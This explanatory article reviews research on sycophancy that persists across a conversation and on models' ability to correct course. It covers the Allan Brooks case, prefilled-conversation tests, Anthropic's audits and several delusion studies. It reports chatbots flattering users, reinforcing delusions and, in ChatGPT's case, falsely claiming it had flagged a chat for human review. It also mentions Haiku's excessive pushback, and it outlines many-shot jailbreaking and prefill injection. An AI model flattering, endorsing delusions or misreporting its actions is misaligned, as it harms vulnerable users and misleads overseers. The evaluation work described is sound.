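# Persistence of sycophancy in conversations and models' ability to correct course

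## Why earlier replies affect later ones, and what can be measured

Sycophancy in a language model means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true or would help them. The simplest tests measure it in a single reply to a single message. Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether a model that has already flattered a user or gone along with a delusion continues to do so in later replies.

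*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives a detailed account of ChatGPT's conversation with Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area. On 6 May 2025 Brooks asked about the number pi. Within 36 messages ChatGPT was praising him for seeing what leading physicists had barely begun to suspect. Over the next two and a half weeks it persuaded him that he had founded a new branch of mathematics, that this mathematics broke the encryption protecting banks and governments, and that he should warn the authorities, which he did. Brooks repeatedly asked whether he was crazy, and on 13 May he asked whether the theory existed only inside the conversation, but ChatGPT kept reassuring him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages. The tools flagged ChatGPT for unwavering agreement in 86% of them and for flattering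 Brooks as unique in 91%.

A second chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks stop believing in his theory, though not at the first attempt. When he first described the theory to Gemini, it replied that if the theory were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new Gemini chat. He had realised that his earlier prompts were leading, so this time he posed a hypothetical and asked how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the odds that it was real at close to zero. Because Brooks started a new chat and changed his wording at the same time, we can't tell from this case which of the two mattered.

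Brooks then took Gemini's objections back to ChatGPT, which defended the theory. For about half an hour he pasted each chatbot's messages into the other, until ChatGPT apologised and conceded. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brooks gives the same order of events. The authorities' silence made him less certain, Gemini's verdict ended his certainty, and ChatGPT's admission came last.

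### How the conversation gets into the next reply

Each time a user sends a message, the software around a chat model gives the model the conversation so far, and the model writes the next reply as a continuation of that text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, which means that by default the developer sends the full history with every request. That history includes the model's own replies, so a compliment in its third reply is part of the input for its fourth. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attention mechanism weighs how relevant each earlier piece of text is to the next word.

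A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time. Nicholls and colleagues note that the limit for the original ChatGPT was 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. GPT-4o, the model at issue in Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, could read 128,000 tokens, which at the same ratio is about 94,000 words. Brooks's conversation ran to more than a million words, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), so the model could read less than a tenth of it at once. In April 2025, ChatGPT also gained a memory feature that carried over details from a user's earlier chats, so starting a new chat clears most of the history but perhaps not all of it. Adler still recommends that companies nudge users into new chats to avoid a relapse.

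Sycophantic replies make later sycophancy more likely for several reasons, and different experiments detect different ones. One reason is that models adapt their output to patterns in the preceding text, an ability known as in-context learning. Attackers exploit this ability in many-shot jailbreaking, where they fill the model's input with examples of an assistant doing something forbidden. The more examples there are, the more likely the model is to do it too. Forty flattering replies in a conversation likewise give the model forty examples of the assistant flattering the user.

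Models also tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. Anthropic describes Claude as reading the earlier dialogue as its own and trying to stay in line with it, and compares changing direction to steering a moving ship. *AMEL* (2026) tested models on a run of unrelated questions whose answers mostly went one way, with no user opinion in the prompt. It still found a lean toward the earlier answers. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small model, Mistral-7B, tended to keep requesting more information while its own replies stayed in the history, and answered once the experimenters removed them. Neither experiment is about flattery, but they suggest that some of what looks like persistent sycophancy could be ordinary self-consistency.

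The user can also keep sycophancy going. Someone who wants praise at the start usually still wants it later and may have more at stake, as Brooks did by the second week, when he had written to the NSA and the Canadian police. A model unaffected by its own earlier replies could still give in every time because the user kept pressing for praise. From outside, it would look the same as a model that was influenced by those replies. In practice the two effects reinforce each other, since the user's messages shape the replies and the replies strengthen the user's beliefs.

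Training makes models generally more inclined to agree with users. Developers train chat models partly on human preference data, which records people's judgements of how a model ought to respond, and people who like to hear that they are right will reward a model for telling them so. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT favoured user satisfaction so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it after complaints. But approval can't be the whole explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) finds that models already drop correct answers when the user merely asks "Are you sure?" after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences normally comes after that stage.

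OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its example was a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI gave no figures. The statement also concerns conversation length more than the effect of earlier lapses, since the model in the example starts well and has no earlier bad reply to build on.

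### Onset, persistence and course-correction

An invented ten-turn conversation, counting each message as one turn, helps distinguish three things. At turn 1, a woman planning to open a bakery asks what rent to expect, and at turn 2 the model gives a sensible range. At turn 3 she gives her forecast of 900 loaves a day in a village of 1,200 people, and at turn 4 the model replies that this is far too high. At turn 5 she writes that she has put her heart into the plan and that all her friends believe in it, and at turn 6 the model calls the forecast ambitious but realistic.

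Turn 6 is the onset, the first turn at which the model becomes sycophantic. A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed it. *FIGS* (2026), a multi-turn sycophancy test, points out that a model can't give way to pressure before there has been any. At turn 7 the woman asks whether to sign the lease, and at turn 8 the model shows persistence by citing the forecast and telling her to go ahead. At turn 9 she asks for a letter to her bank. The model persists again if it puts 900 loaves in the letter, and course-corrects if it instead tells her that it was wrong to call the forecast realistic and that she should hold off signing.

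A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. Take two imaginary models. The first lapses in only 2% of replies while it is behaving well, but once it has lapsed it has just a 10% chance of recovering at each further reply. The second lapses in 10% of replies and recovers with a 60% chance. Over the five replies of a ten-turn conversation, the first model gets through without a lapse about 90% of the time and the second about 59%. Anyone testing from a clean start would prefer the first. But its lapses last ten replies on average, against fewer than two for the second, and in a test that begins just after a lapse it would score 10% to the other's 60%. Neither score is wrong. They answer different questions, and a user who has already had three weeks of flattery cares mostly about the second one. (Carryover, which *Old Habits Die Hard* and similar studies measure, is a further quantity: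 the rise in the chance of a behaviour when the previous reply already showed it.)

Deciding what counts as a correction is harder than the bakery example suggests. If the model writes 150 loaves in the letter without mentioning the change, the bank gets a better number, but the woman may still sign the lease. If she reports at turn 9 that her brother thinks the forecast is mad, and the model then agrees with him, it may have reconsidered, or it may have given way again, this time to a correct view. ChatGPT's concession to Brooks is ambiguous in the same way, because it came after he had pressed Gemini's case for half an hour, and it congratulated him for the challenge.

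Researchers can test whether a model changes its answer because of evidence or to comply with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* compares answers a model held firmly with answers it held loosely. Evidence should change the loosely held answers more often, so if both kinds change equally often when the user disagrees, the model is complying. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) supplies the assistant's first verdict and runs every item twice, once with each of the two possible verdicts, so that abandoning a right answer and abandoning a wrong one both count as yielding. It then takes the rate at which the model changes its verdict after the user objects and subtracts the rate after a neutral message, because models fairly often drop supplied verdicts without any pressure.

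A model can also retract a particular claim but stay generally agreeable. The bakery model might retract the 900 loaves and, one turn later, tell the woman that her plan to sell only rye is inspired. Something similar happened to Brooks, as ChatGPT retracted its claims about the mathematics but kept giving him the answers he wanted. When he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it repeatedly assured him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. Nolan reports that it had not. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the assurances so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

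A test that tracks one false belief would score that as a recovery, while a test that grades flattery in general might not. The coding scheme in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), which covers errors of all kinds, similarly separates repeating a false claim from carrying over a style or an assumption. It exempts normal continuity, such as referring correctly to earlier work. Nicholls and colleagues also score acceptance of a delusional premise separately from praise of the user, because the two did not reliably occur together in their data.

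### Prefilling

Waiting for a lapse to happen is slow. The first imaginary model above would need about fifty replies to produce one. Researchers therefore often start from a conversation that has already gone wrong, a technique called prefilling. It works like this:

1. The researcher takes an existing conversation, real or role-played, in which the assistant's replies have gone wrong or may have.
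2. They cut it off just after a user's message, or cut it earlier and add a test message of their own.
3. They send the text to the model under test and label the earlier replies as the assistant's. Anthropic's interface permits this, since earlier replies need not have come from Claude.
4. The model writes the next reply.
5. A human rater, or a judge model (a language model that grades other models' replies), decides whether that reply carries on or breaks away.

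Nicholls and colleagues call their version injected context and point out that the model has no formal basis for telling injected replies from its own. Anthropic uses the technique to see whether newer Claude models can recover from conversations that older ones sometimes handled badly. Developers also use the word in a narrower sense, for writing the opening words of the model's next reply. None of the tests described here depend on that separate procedure.

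Prefilling gives every model the same history, so differences between the replies come from the models. However, the earlier replies may have been written by another model, so the history can show a model endorsing 900 loaves when it would never have done so. This could make the test too hard, because the model has to recover from a mistake it would not have made. It could also make the test too easy, if an unfamiliar style or an unusually wild claim stands out enough to prompt a second look. Either way, the test measures how well a model recovers from a given lapse, but not how often it would make that lapse on its own.

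Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, use a variant that avoids borrowed replies. They take real conversations with the model, keep the user's messages unchanged, and replace the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged". The model then writes a new final reply. They also repeat the placeholder until it matches the length of the original replies, to test whether the shorter history explains any difference. They built the method for tasks such as coding and arithmetic, but it would suit sycophancy well because it keeps the user's pressure and removes the model's own earlier replies. One limitation is that the recorded user can't react to the altered replies.

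Prefilling's other built-in limit is that researchers usually grade only the next reply. A model may correct itself once and relapse when the user objects, or it may hedge at first and correct itself fully two replies later. In Brooks's conversation, a grader who read only ChatGPT's first answer to Gemini's objections would have recorded persistence, but one who graded its reply half an hour later would have recorded course-correction.

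## Anthropic's tests of Claude on conversations already under way

In December 2025, Anthropic published the results of two prefilled tests, in which a model continues an existing conversation. The conversations were with older Claude models, and users had shared them with Anthropic through the feedback button on claude.ai. One test used conversations about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm. The other used a broad set of conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, scored highest on the first test and lowest on the second.

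| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply to one clearly risky message about suicide or self-harm | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Appropriate behaviour over a whole conversation on these subjects | 86% | 78% | – | 56% |
| Appropriate reply to a prefilled conversation on these subjects | 91% | 73% | – | 36% |
| Course-correction in a prefilled, possibly sycophantic conversation | 10% | 16.5% | 37% | – |

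(A dash marks a figure that the text of the post does not give.)

Opus 4.1 did almost as well as its successors on single messages about suicide and self-harm. The gap was larger in longer conversations, and largest when the model had to continue a conversation that an older Claude model had begun. Testing only single messages would have missed most of the improvement.

Anthropic first reported a score of 70% for Opus 4.5 on the prefilled suicide and self-harm test, but later corrected it to 91%. In the system card for Opus 4.6 (the document of test results released with the model), Anthropic explains that the lower score came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5. The two versions differed by 21 points, more than the final Opus 4.5 differed from Sonnet 4.5. A model's ability to recover can evidently change a lot during its development.

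### The automated audit

Anthropic also measures sycophancy in conversations it generates from scratch. In its automated behavioural audit, one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test. A judge model then grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades. In the December post, Anthropic reported that its three 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Anthropic has publicly released a version of the audit, called Petri. In November 2025 the 4.5 models did better on Petri's sycophancy measure than every other frontier model Anthropic compared them with.

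These scores are relative. A score 80% lower than Opus 4.1's could mean a fall from 2 points to 0.4 or from 0.5 to 0.1, and the points are not percentages of replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes a later version of the audit, explains why the company distrusts the absolute numbers. The judge grades every transcript on nearly every kind of behaviour, even if the scenario gave the model little opportunity to show it, so adding scenarios about spreadsheets, for example, would lower the average sycophancy score without any change in the model.

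The audit and prefilled-test results for Opus 4.5 are compatible. Most of the audit's conversations presumably start with no earlier lapse, whereas the prefilled test starts after a lapse may have happened. Opus 4.5 could therefore resemble the first imaginary model of the previous section, which rarely lapsed and rarely recovered. But the 10% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

### What the 10% leaves open

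Anthropic did not limit its sycophancy test to conversations in which Claude had actually replied badly, so the score does not measure how often a model recovers from a bad reply. If Claude had flattered the user in 200 of 1,000 conversations, a model that corrected course in 100 of those 200 would score 10%, despite recovering half the time. If Claude had flattered the user in all 1,000, the same score would mean that the model recovered one time in ten.

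Haiku's result narrows this range a little. If all three models continued the same conversations, and every correction credited to Haiku was needed, then at least 37% of the conversations needed correction. Opus 4.5 would then have corrected at most 27% of those (10 out of 37), which is still poor. The second assumption is questionable, though, because Anthropic says that Haiku's pushback can feel excessive. If the grader gave credit for needless pushback, Haiku's score would be inflated, and Opus 4.5's true rate could be higher than 27%.

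It is also unclear from the post's text how the grader treated a good reply in a conversation with nothing to correct. If such replies counted as successes, Opus 4.5 failed 90% of the time even though the test included harmless conversations, which would be very hard to reconcile with the audit. More likely, they counted as non-corrections and lowered every model's score.

The text gives no sample size either. With 100 conversations per model, chance could easily produce the 6.5-point gap between Opus and Sonnet. Haiku's 27-point lead over Opus would be unlikely to arise by chance even with 50 conversations per model. Haiku therefore probably did do better than Opus by the grader's standard, but the absolute scores of all three models are almost impossible to interpret.

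### Warmth and pushback

Anthropic attributes the scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It trained Haiku 4.5 with an emphasis on pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which it thinks probably explains that model's low score. This would mean that a friendlier model is more reluctant to tell users its earlier replies were too kind.

That would also fit with Opus 4.5's 91% on suicide and self-harm. A warm reply that points someone to a helpline can be the right one without contradicting the user, whereas correcting flattery usually means disappointing someone. But Haiku and Opus differ in much more than their training on pushback. Haiku is also a smaller model, and two models are too few to separate the possible causes.

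A direct test would train two copies of one model, one with extra training to push back and one without. Both would continue two sets of conversations: one in which human raters agree that the earlier replies were sycophantic, and one in which the earlier praise was deserved. If Anthropic is right, the copy trained to push back should correct more of the first set, and users should find it colder. If it also retracted deserved praise in the second set, the training would have made it more disagreeable rather than better at judging. The test could also replace the old replies with "Acknowledged", as Li and colleagues did. If Opus 4.5 flattered the user just as much without seeing those replies, the flattery would come mainly from the user's messages or the model's own tendencies, rather than from consistency with its earlier replies.

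Results from later releases are consistent with a trade-off, though they don't isolate the cause. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, its term for replies with an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than previous models but did worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and on the wet-blanket measure.

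### Sycophancy in requests for personal guidance

In April 2026 Anthropic published *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*. Researchers sampled a million claude.ai conversations from March and April and kept one per user, about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, someone asked what they should do in their own life, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to a person they liked. An automatic classifier then checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

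Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic concentrated on relationship conversations because they were common enough to account for the most sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In other cases, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

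Anthropic points to pushback from users as one cause of sycophancy. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those where the user did not. People also pushed back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations against an average of 15% in other domains. But this seems to explain little of the higher rate of sycophancy about relationships, which is 16 points above the rate for guidance in general. Pushback was 6 points more common in those conversations, and sycophancy was 9 points more common when users pushed back, which together account for about half a percentage point. Unless pushback has a far stronger effect in conversations about relationships, most of the gap must have other causes, perhaps the one-sided accounts.

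The rise from 9% to 18% also doesn't isolate the effect of pushback. A conversation with pushback has at least one more reply in which Claude can be sycophantic. And Claude can fail one of the classifier's criteria, holding a position when challenged, only if someone has challenged it. The rise is consistent with the experiments on objections described earlier, which used a neutral message as the control.

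Anthropic collected the kinds of user pushback that had led to sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying large amounts of one-sided detail. The researchers built synthetic relationship scenarios around these patterns. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how the model should behave. Anthropic used this data in training its next models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

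It then tested both models with prefilling. The researchers selected shared conversations about personal guidance in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, gave the new model part of each one and graded its reply. This fixed the main flaw in the 2025 test, because every conversation contained sycophancy to recover from. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. Both new models were also less sycophantic across all the kinds of guidance in the study.

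In one of the conversations, a person asked whether their texts to someone were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer back and forth once the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts themselves weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It used the conversation history as evidence about the person, so a long history can inform a model's answer as well as pull it toward repeating itself. In another conversation, someone who wanted praise for their writing eventually asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, whereas Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information.

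How much of this improvement came from the new training data is unknown. Anthropic makes no causal claim, because many things change between generations of Claude and it had no otherwise identical model trained without the data. The synthetic scenarios covered only relationships, so the wider improvement could mean that the training taught something general about holding steady under pressure. It could equally come from some other change in the models. The choice of conversations may also favor newer models slightly, since a collection of older models' failures over-represents whatever those models were especially bad at.

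Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for automatic grading, and its staff checked a small subset by hand, limited to conversations that users had given permission to review. Because the grader is from the same family as the tested models, it could apply some of the same standards for what counts as kind or fair.

The 2026 results can't be compared directly with the 10% from 2025, so the difference doesn't show that Claude has learned to recover. The 2025 set was broad and unfiltered, while the 2026 set held only guidance conversations with a known lapse. The tests also count different things, since one measures sycophancy and the other course-correction. In the bakery example, suppose the model has called the forecast of 900 loaves realistic, and the woman next asks which oven to buy. A reply that sensibly compares ovens contains no new flattery, so a grader looking for sycophancy might pass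 it. But it isn't a course-correction, because she still believes the forecast. A model could therefore have a low sycophancy rate and a low correction rate on the same conversations. The 9%, 18% and 25% are a third kind of measure, since they describe whole conversations as they happened, without prefilling.

### Results for later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the prefilled suicide and self-harm test for Opus 4.6. It reports that the model had the best score so far, but within the margin of error of Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.6's replies were shorter and recommended help more directly, and they suggested a wider range of resources, not just national crisis lines.

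The mental health sections of several later cards contain no prefilled test. They give results for single messages and for whole conversations with a simulated user, but the conversation test has changed so much that its scores don't show a trend. Opus 4.6 behaved appropriately in 82% of these conversations according to its own card, but in only 64% according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had replaced its grader with two stricter ones, one for suicide and one for self-harm. Mythos Preview scored 94% in its own card and 54% in the card for Opus 4.8, where Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of the tests. The lower score of Fable 5.1 in September 2026 (60%) compared with Opus 4.5 in 2025 (86%) is therefore not evidence of a decline.

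Comparisons within one card are safer, and they show how much Claude's behavior depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation begins. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of suicide and self-harm conversations without a system prompt and in 94% with the one used on claude.ai. Anthropic also reports some regressions on this subject in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it largely fixed by changing the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic ran the suicide and self-harm tests of December 2025 without a system prompt, so Claude may have recovered better in the actual product than those results suggest.

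Reviewers have also looked at whether models hold a position once they have taken it. Anthropic reports that in conversations about disordered eating, Opus 4.8 was less likely than Opus 4.7 to reverse a safety-based refusal (such as declining to optimise a severely restricted diet) after the user pushed back. Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which Anthropic lists as an area for further work. These are policy experts' observations, reported without rates.

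The closest measure to a prefilled test in the Mythos 5.1 card is full-turn prefill susceptibility, an audit measure in which the auditing model prefills harmful replies and the judge grades what the tested model does next. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Opus 5 but less so than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The measure covers many kinds of harmful behaviour, so it can't be used as a measure of recovery from flattery. For example, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to prefilling.

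Anthropic starts only a few of the audit's sessions with real transcripts, partly because an older model's replies differ from a newer one's. Anthropic also says very long conversations are a blind spot of the audit, so it largely leaves out cases like Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT.

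## Delusional conversations handed to other models

Anthropic's prefilled tests cover only Claude. Nicholls and colleagues gave one delusional conversation to five models from four companies. Some models gave more dangerous replies as they received more of the conversation, while others gave more careful ones.

A researcher produced the conversation in September 2025 by playing a fictional user, Lee, in ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.0 Instant. Lee is depressed and withdrawn, and over 116 turns he comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. ChatGPT goes along with him, and by the end it has taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence. By then, Lee thinks he has an administrator's power to edit reality.

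The researchers gave each model either none of this history, the first 50 turns or all 116 turns, followed by a test message. In one message Lee asks for support in stopping his psychiatric medication, and in another he reports that his reflection moved on its own. The researchers used twelve messages with all three history lengths and four with only the full history, which produced 200 replies across the models. Human coders, who didn't know which model had written each reply, scored nearly all the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours (such as accepting the delusion as true) and four protective ones (such as challenging it or suggesting outside help). These scores were averaged to give each model a risk score and a safety score.

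GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so it had less room to get worse. GPT-5.2 Instant's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 over the first 50 turns, while its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history, while its risk score stayed low.

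The conversation history probably helped these two models because a single strange message is ambiguous. When Lee claimed root access to reality with no earlier conversation, GPT-5.2 treated it as a metaphor and offered to help him write a creative manifesto. After fifty turns, there was much less doubt that he meant it literally.

### How the safer models broke away

Opus 4.5 typically opened with some variant of "Lee, I need to pause here". It then described his experience as a symptom, dropped the Anima persona, admitted that it had helped to build the delusion, and urged him to contact someone. It also told him that it wasn't abandoning him. GPT-5.2 took responsibility too, telling Lee in one reply that it should have redirected him much more firmly and that it was sorry. (Neither model had written the replies it was apologising for.)

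Nicholls and colleagues think these admissions matter because a user may experience an unexplained reversal as a betrayal. GPT-5.2 sometimes recast the earlier claims as metaphor instead, which they suspect could feel like gaslighting. They didn't test either idea on real users.

In one test message, Lee asks for a letter telling his family about the simulation, much as the bakery owner asked for one to her bank. GPT-5.2 told him that it couldn't present the simulation as literal truth, and drafted a letter saying that he has been questioning reality and needs support. This counts as a full correction because the model changed the content and was open about the change.

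Opus 4.5 had some lapses when given the full history. In one reply it argued against recruiting followers but assured Lee that the log and their "resonance" were real. In another it referred him to outside help while calling itself Anima, his partner. Gemini routinely gave similar replies. For example, it urged Lee to stay on his mood stabilisers so that he could go on cataloguing glitches. Such a reply may prevent immediate harm, but it doesn't correct course, because it gives Lee another reason to believe in the simulation.

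When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test and asked the models to assess themselves, GPT-4o defended its responses. Gemini frankly described how it had reinforced the delusions, so its problem wasn't ignorance.

The study has one storyline and, in almost every case, one reply per model, message and history length. The researchers checked two cases by generating five more replies to each. Opus 4.5 took the same stance all five times, and Grok encouraged a veiled suicidal message four of five times. So the big differences between models are unlikely to be due to chance, but Opus 4.5's drop from 2.79 to 2.47 could be. Lee's beliefs also become more extreme as the conversation gets longer, so the effects of length and severity can't be separated. Each test stopped after one reply, so it's unknown whether Lee could have talked Opus 4.5 back into being Anima.

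### Why an old model can appear to recover

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 histories of up to 20 messages from real conversations of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They prefilled the conversation up to each user message and had the model under test reply. They then restored the original reply before the next user message, so the model never built on its own answers.

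A judge model, GPT-5.1, looked for 16 behaviours. Four of them make up the delusional category: endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, claiming abilities the model lacks, and introducing metaphysical themes.

| Replies | Delusional category | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
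| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 31% | 15.2% | 32.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 28% | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 27% | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

(Claude's figures for the whole category are simple averages of the four behaviours. For the other rows, the same method comes within half a point of the published rate.)

The second row is the most useful for interpreting tests of recovery. GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, yet when the researchers ran it again on the same histories, its rate was 36 points lower than the original, even though it hadn't learned anything in between.

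Much of this drop probably comes from the researchers choosing stretches of conversation in which the bad behaviour was unusually frequent. Suppose a model endorses a delusion in half of its replies, at random. Some stretches of ten replies will contain eight endorsements, and the researchers will pick those. If the same model answers the same messages again, it will produce about five endorsements, so it will seem to have corrected three of its eight bad replies even though it hasn't changed.

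Comparing a new model with the original replies therefore exaggerates how well it recovers. GPT-5.4's rate is 71 points below the original rate, but about half of that gap appears when GPT-4o itself is rerun. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the GPT-4o rerun, and its rate is still 35 points lower. Selection may not explain all of GPT-4o's drop. Moore and colleagues point out that the original chats may also have involved system prompts, memory from other conversations or different versions of GPT-4o. Other models also wrote some of the original replies.

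Anthropic's prefilled tests carry the same risk wherever the company chose conversations because an older Claude had handled them badly. The risk is much lower when comparing two models that both write new replies. For instance, selection can't explain why Opus 4.5 did so much better than Opus 4.1 on the suicide and self-harm test.

### What hundreds of extra messages do

Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation before each 20-message stretch. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time without the extra history and 41.1% of the time with 350 more messages. Across the delusional category, each additional 100 messages raised the rate by about 4 percentage points. The extra history had no clear effect on sycophancy.

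The 4-point figure already accounts for how often the earlier assistant replies showed the same behaviour, so GPT-5.4 was not just copying more examples of bad replies. The user's messages or the conversation's length presumably contributed. The self-harm figures are less reliable because they rest on 40 histories from six people. The two percentages also come from partly different sets of conversations, since only long ones could supply 350 earlier messages.

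This seems to contradict Nicholls and colleagues, who found that conversation history made the safer models safer. But they compared no history with 50 turns, whereas Moore and colleagues started with up to 20 messages and added hundreds. Both could be right if the first few dozen messages reveal that the user is unwell and the next few hundred gradually weaken the model's resistance. Nobody has tested one model across that whole range.

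### When a model builds its own history

In both of these studies, the models had to continue conversations in which most of the replies were not their own. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, avoided this by having each of 15 models write all of its own replies. They sent every model the same 30 messages, one for each day of a fictional user's decline. The user begins by asking about online privacy, mentions a bad night spent thinking about being watched on day 3, and by day 10 asks whether coordinated efforts are targeting people like him. Four raters judged when each model stopped taking his questions at face value and began to treat his beliefs as a possible mental health problem.

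| When the model first did so | Models |
|---|---|
| Days 3–6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Days 7–14 | GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.1 Thinking |
| Days 21–26 | Claude Opus 4.1, Haiku 3.5, Opus 4 and Opus 3; GPT-4o; Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Never | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Opus 4.1 went along with the user for 20 days, then on day 21 told him to step back from the chatbot and get professional help. It largely kept to this line afterwards, and it ended the conversation when it received the final message. The model may have broken away from its own earlier replies, but the user's messages had also become more alarming by day 21, and that day's message may simply have been the first one alarming enough to prompt this advice. Sending that message to Opus 4.1 with no history would help distinguish between these explanations.

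Opus 3 moved back and forth between the two ways of responding without settling on one. Haiku 4.5 switched on day 3, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature because the user had reported little more than stress and worry. That fits Anthropic's remark that Haiku's pushback can feel excessive. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days could easily change if the test were repeated.

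### Recognising distress without acting on it

By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant was consistently treating the user's beliefs as a mental health problem, but it never advised him to take a break from the chatbot. Opus 4.5 gave that advice on 23 of the 30 days. The advice matters here because the user's scripted delusions involve AI. The four models that never changed course responded to his decline by becoming more emotionally supportive, but they still accepted his account.

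In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) measured this gap between recognition and action in 4,200 simulated conversations. A language model played users based loosely on 40 reported cases, and six other models replied. Each delusional conversation had a matching one in which the same user was equally distressed but not deluded. In the last quarter of each conversation, the user hinted at suicide, self-harm or harming someone else.

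When the researchers asked the models to rate the user's distress in that last quarter, the models rated it as moderate at least 88% of the time in the delusional conversations and at least 94% in the twins. Some models still did very little in response. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, pointed the user towards help in 37.2% of its replies in the twins but only 8.3% in the delusional versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 showed almost no such drop, and stepped in earlier when the user was deluded.

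To reduce harmful replies, Aquilina and colleagues made the four weaker models assess the user's distress before replying. This cut the odds of a more harmful reply by about 64% in conversations without delusions, but the benefit disappeared almost completely in delusional ones. That would make sense if the models had already recognised the distress but the delusion kept them from acting on it.

A second version worked better. The model first checked whether the user was deluded and then wrote itself advice on how to respond. It endorsed fewer delusions and suggested help more often, though still less often than in the twin conversations. But the check was unreliable. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages in the twin conversations. Having the model summarise the conversation before replying made it less likely to suggest help,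 perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion.

Aquilina and colleagues suspect that a model builds up "narrative debt" each time it leaves a delusional premise unchallenged, and that this debt makes it harder to step in later. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of accepting the user's premises correlated with fewer suggestions of help (−0.44). In the twin conversations, they correlated with slightly more (+0.26). But a model that is bad at spotting delusions will both accept more premises and suggest less help, even if the first doesn't cause the second.

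### Why Opus 4.5 did well in one test and badly in another

Given Lee's full conversation history, Opus 4.5 broke away from the delusion in most of its replies, but in Anthropic's sycophancy test it corrected course only 10% of the time. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, so the explanations below are inferences.

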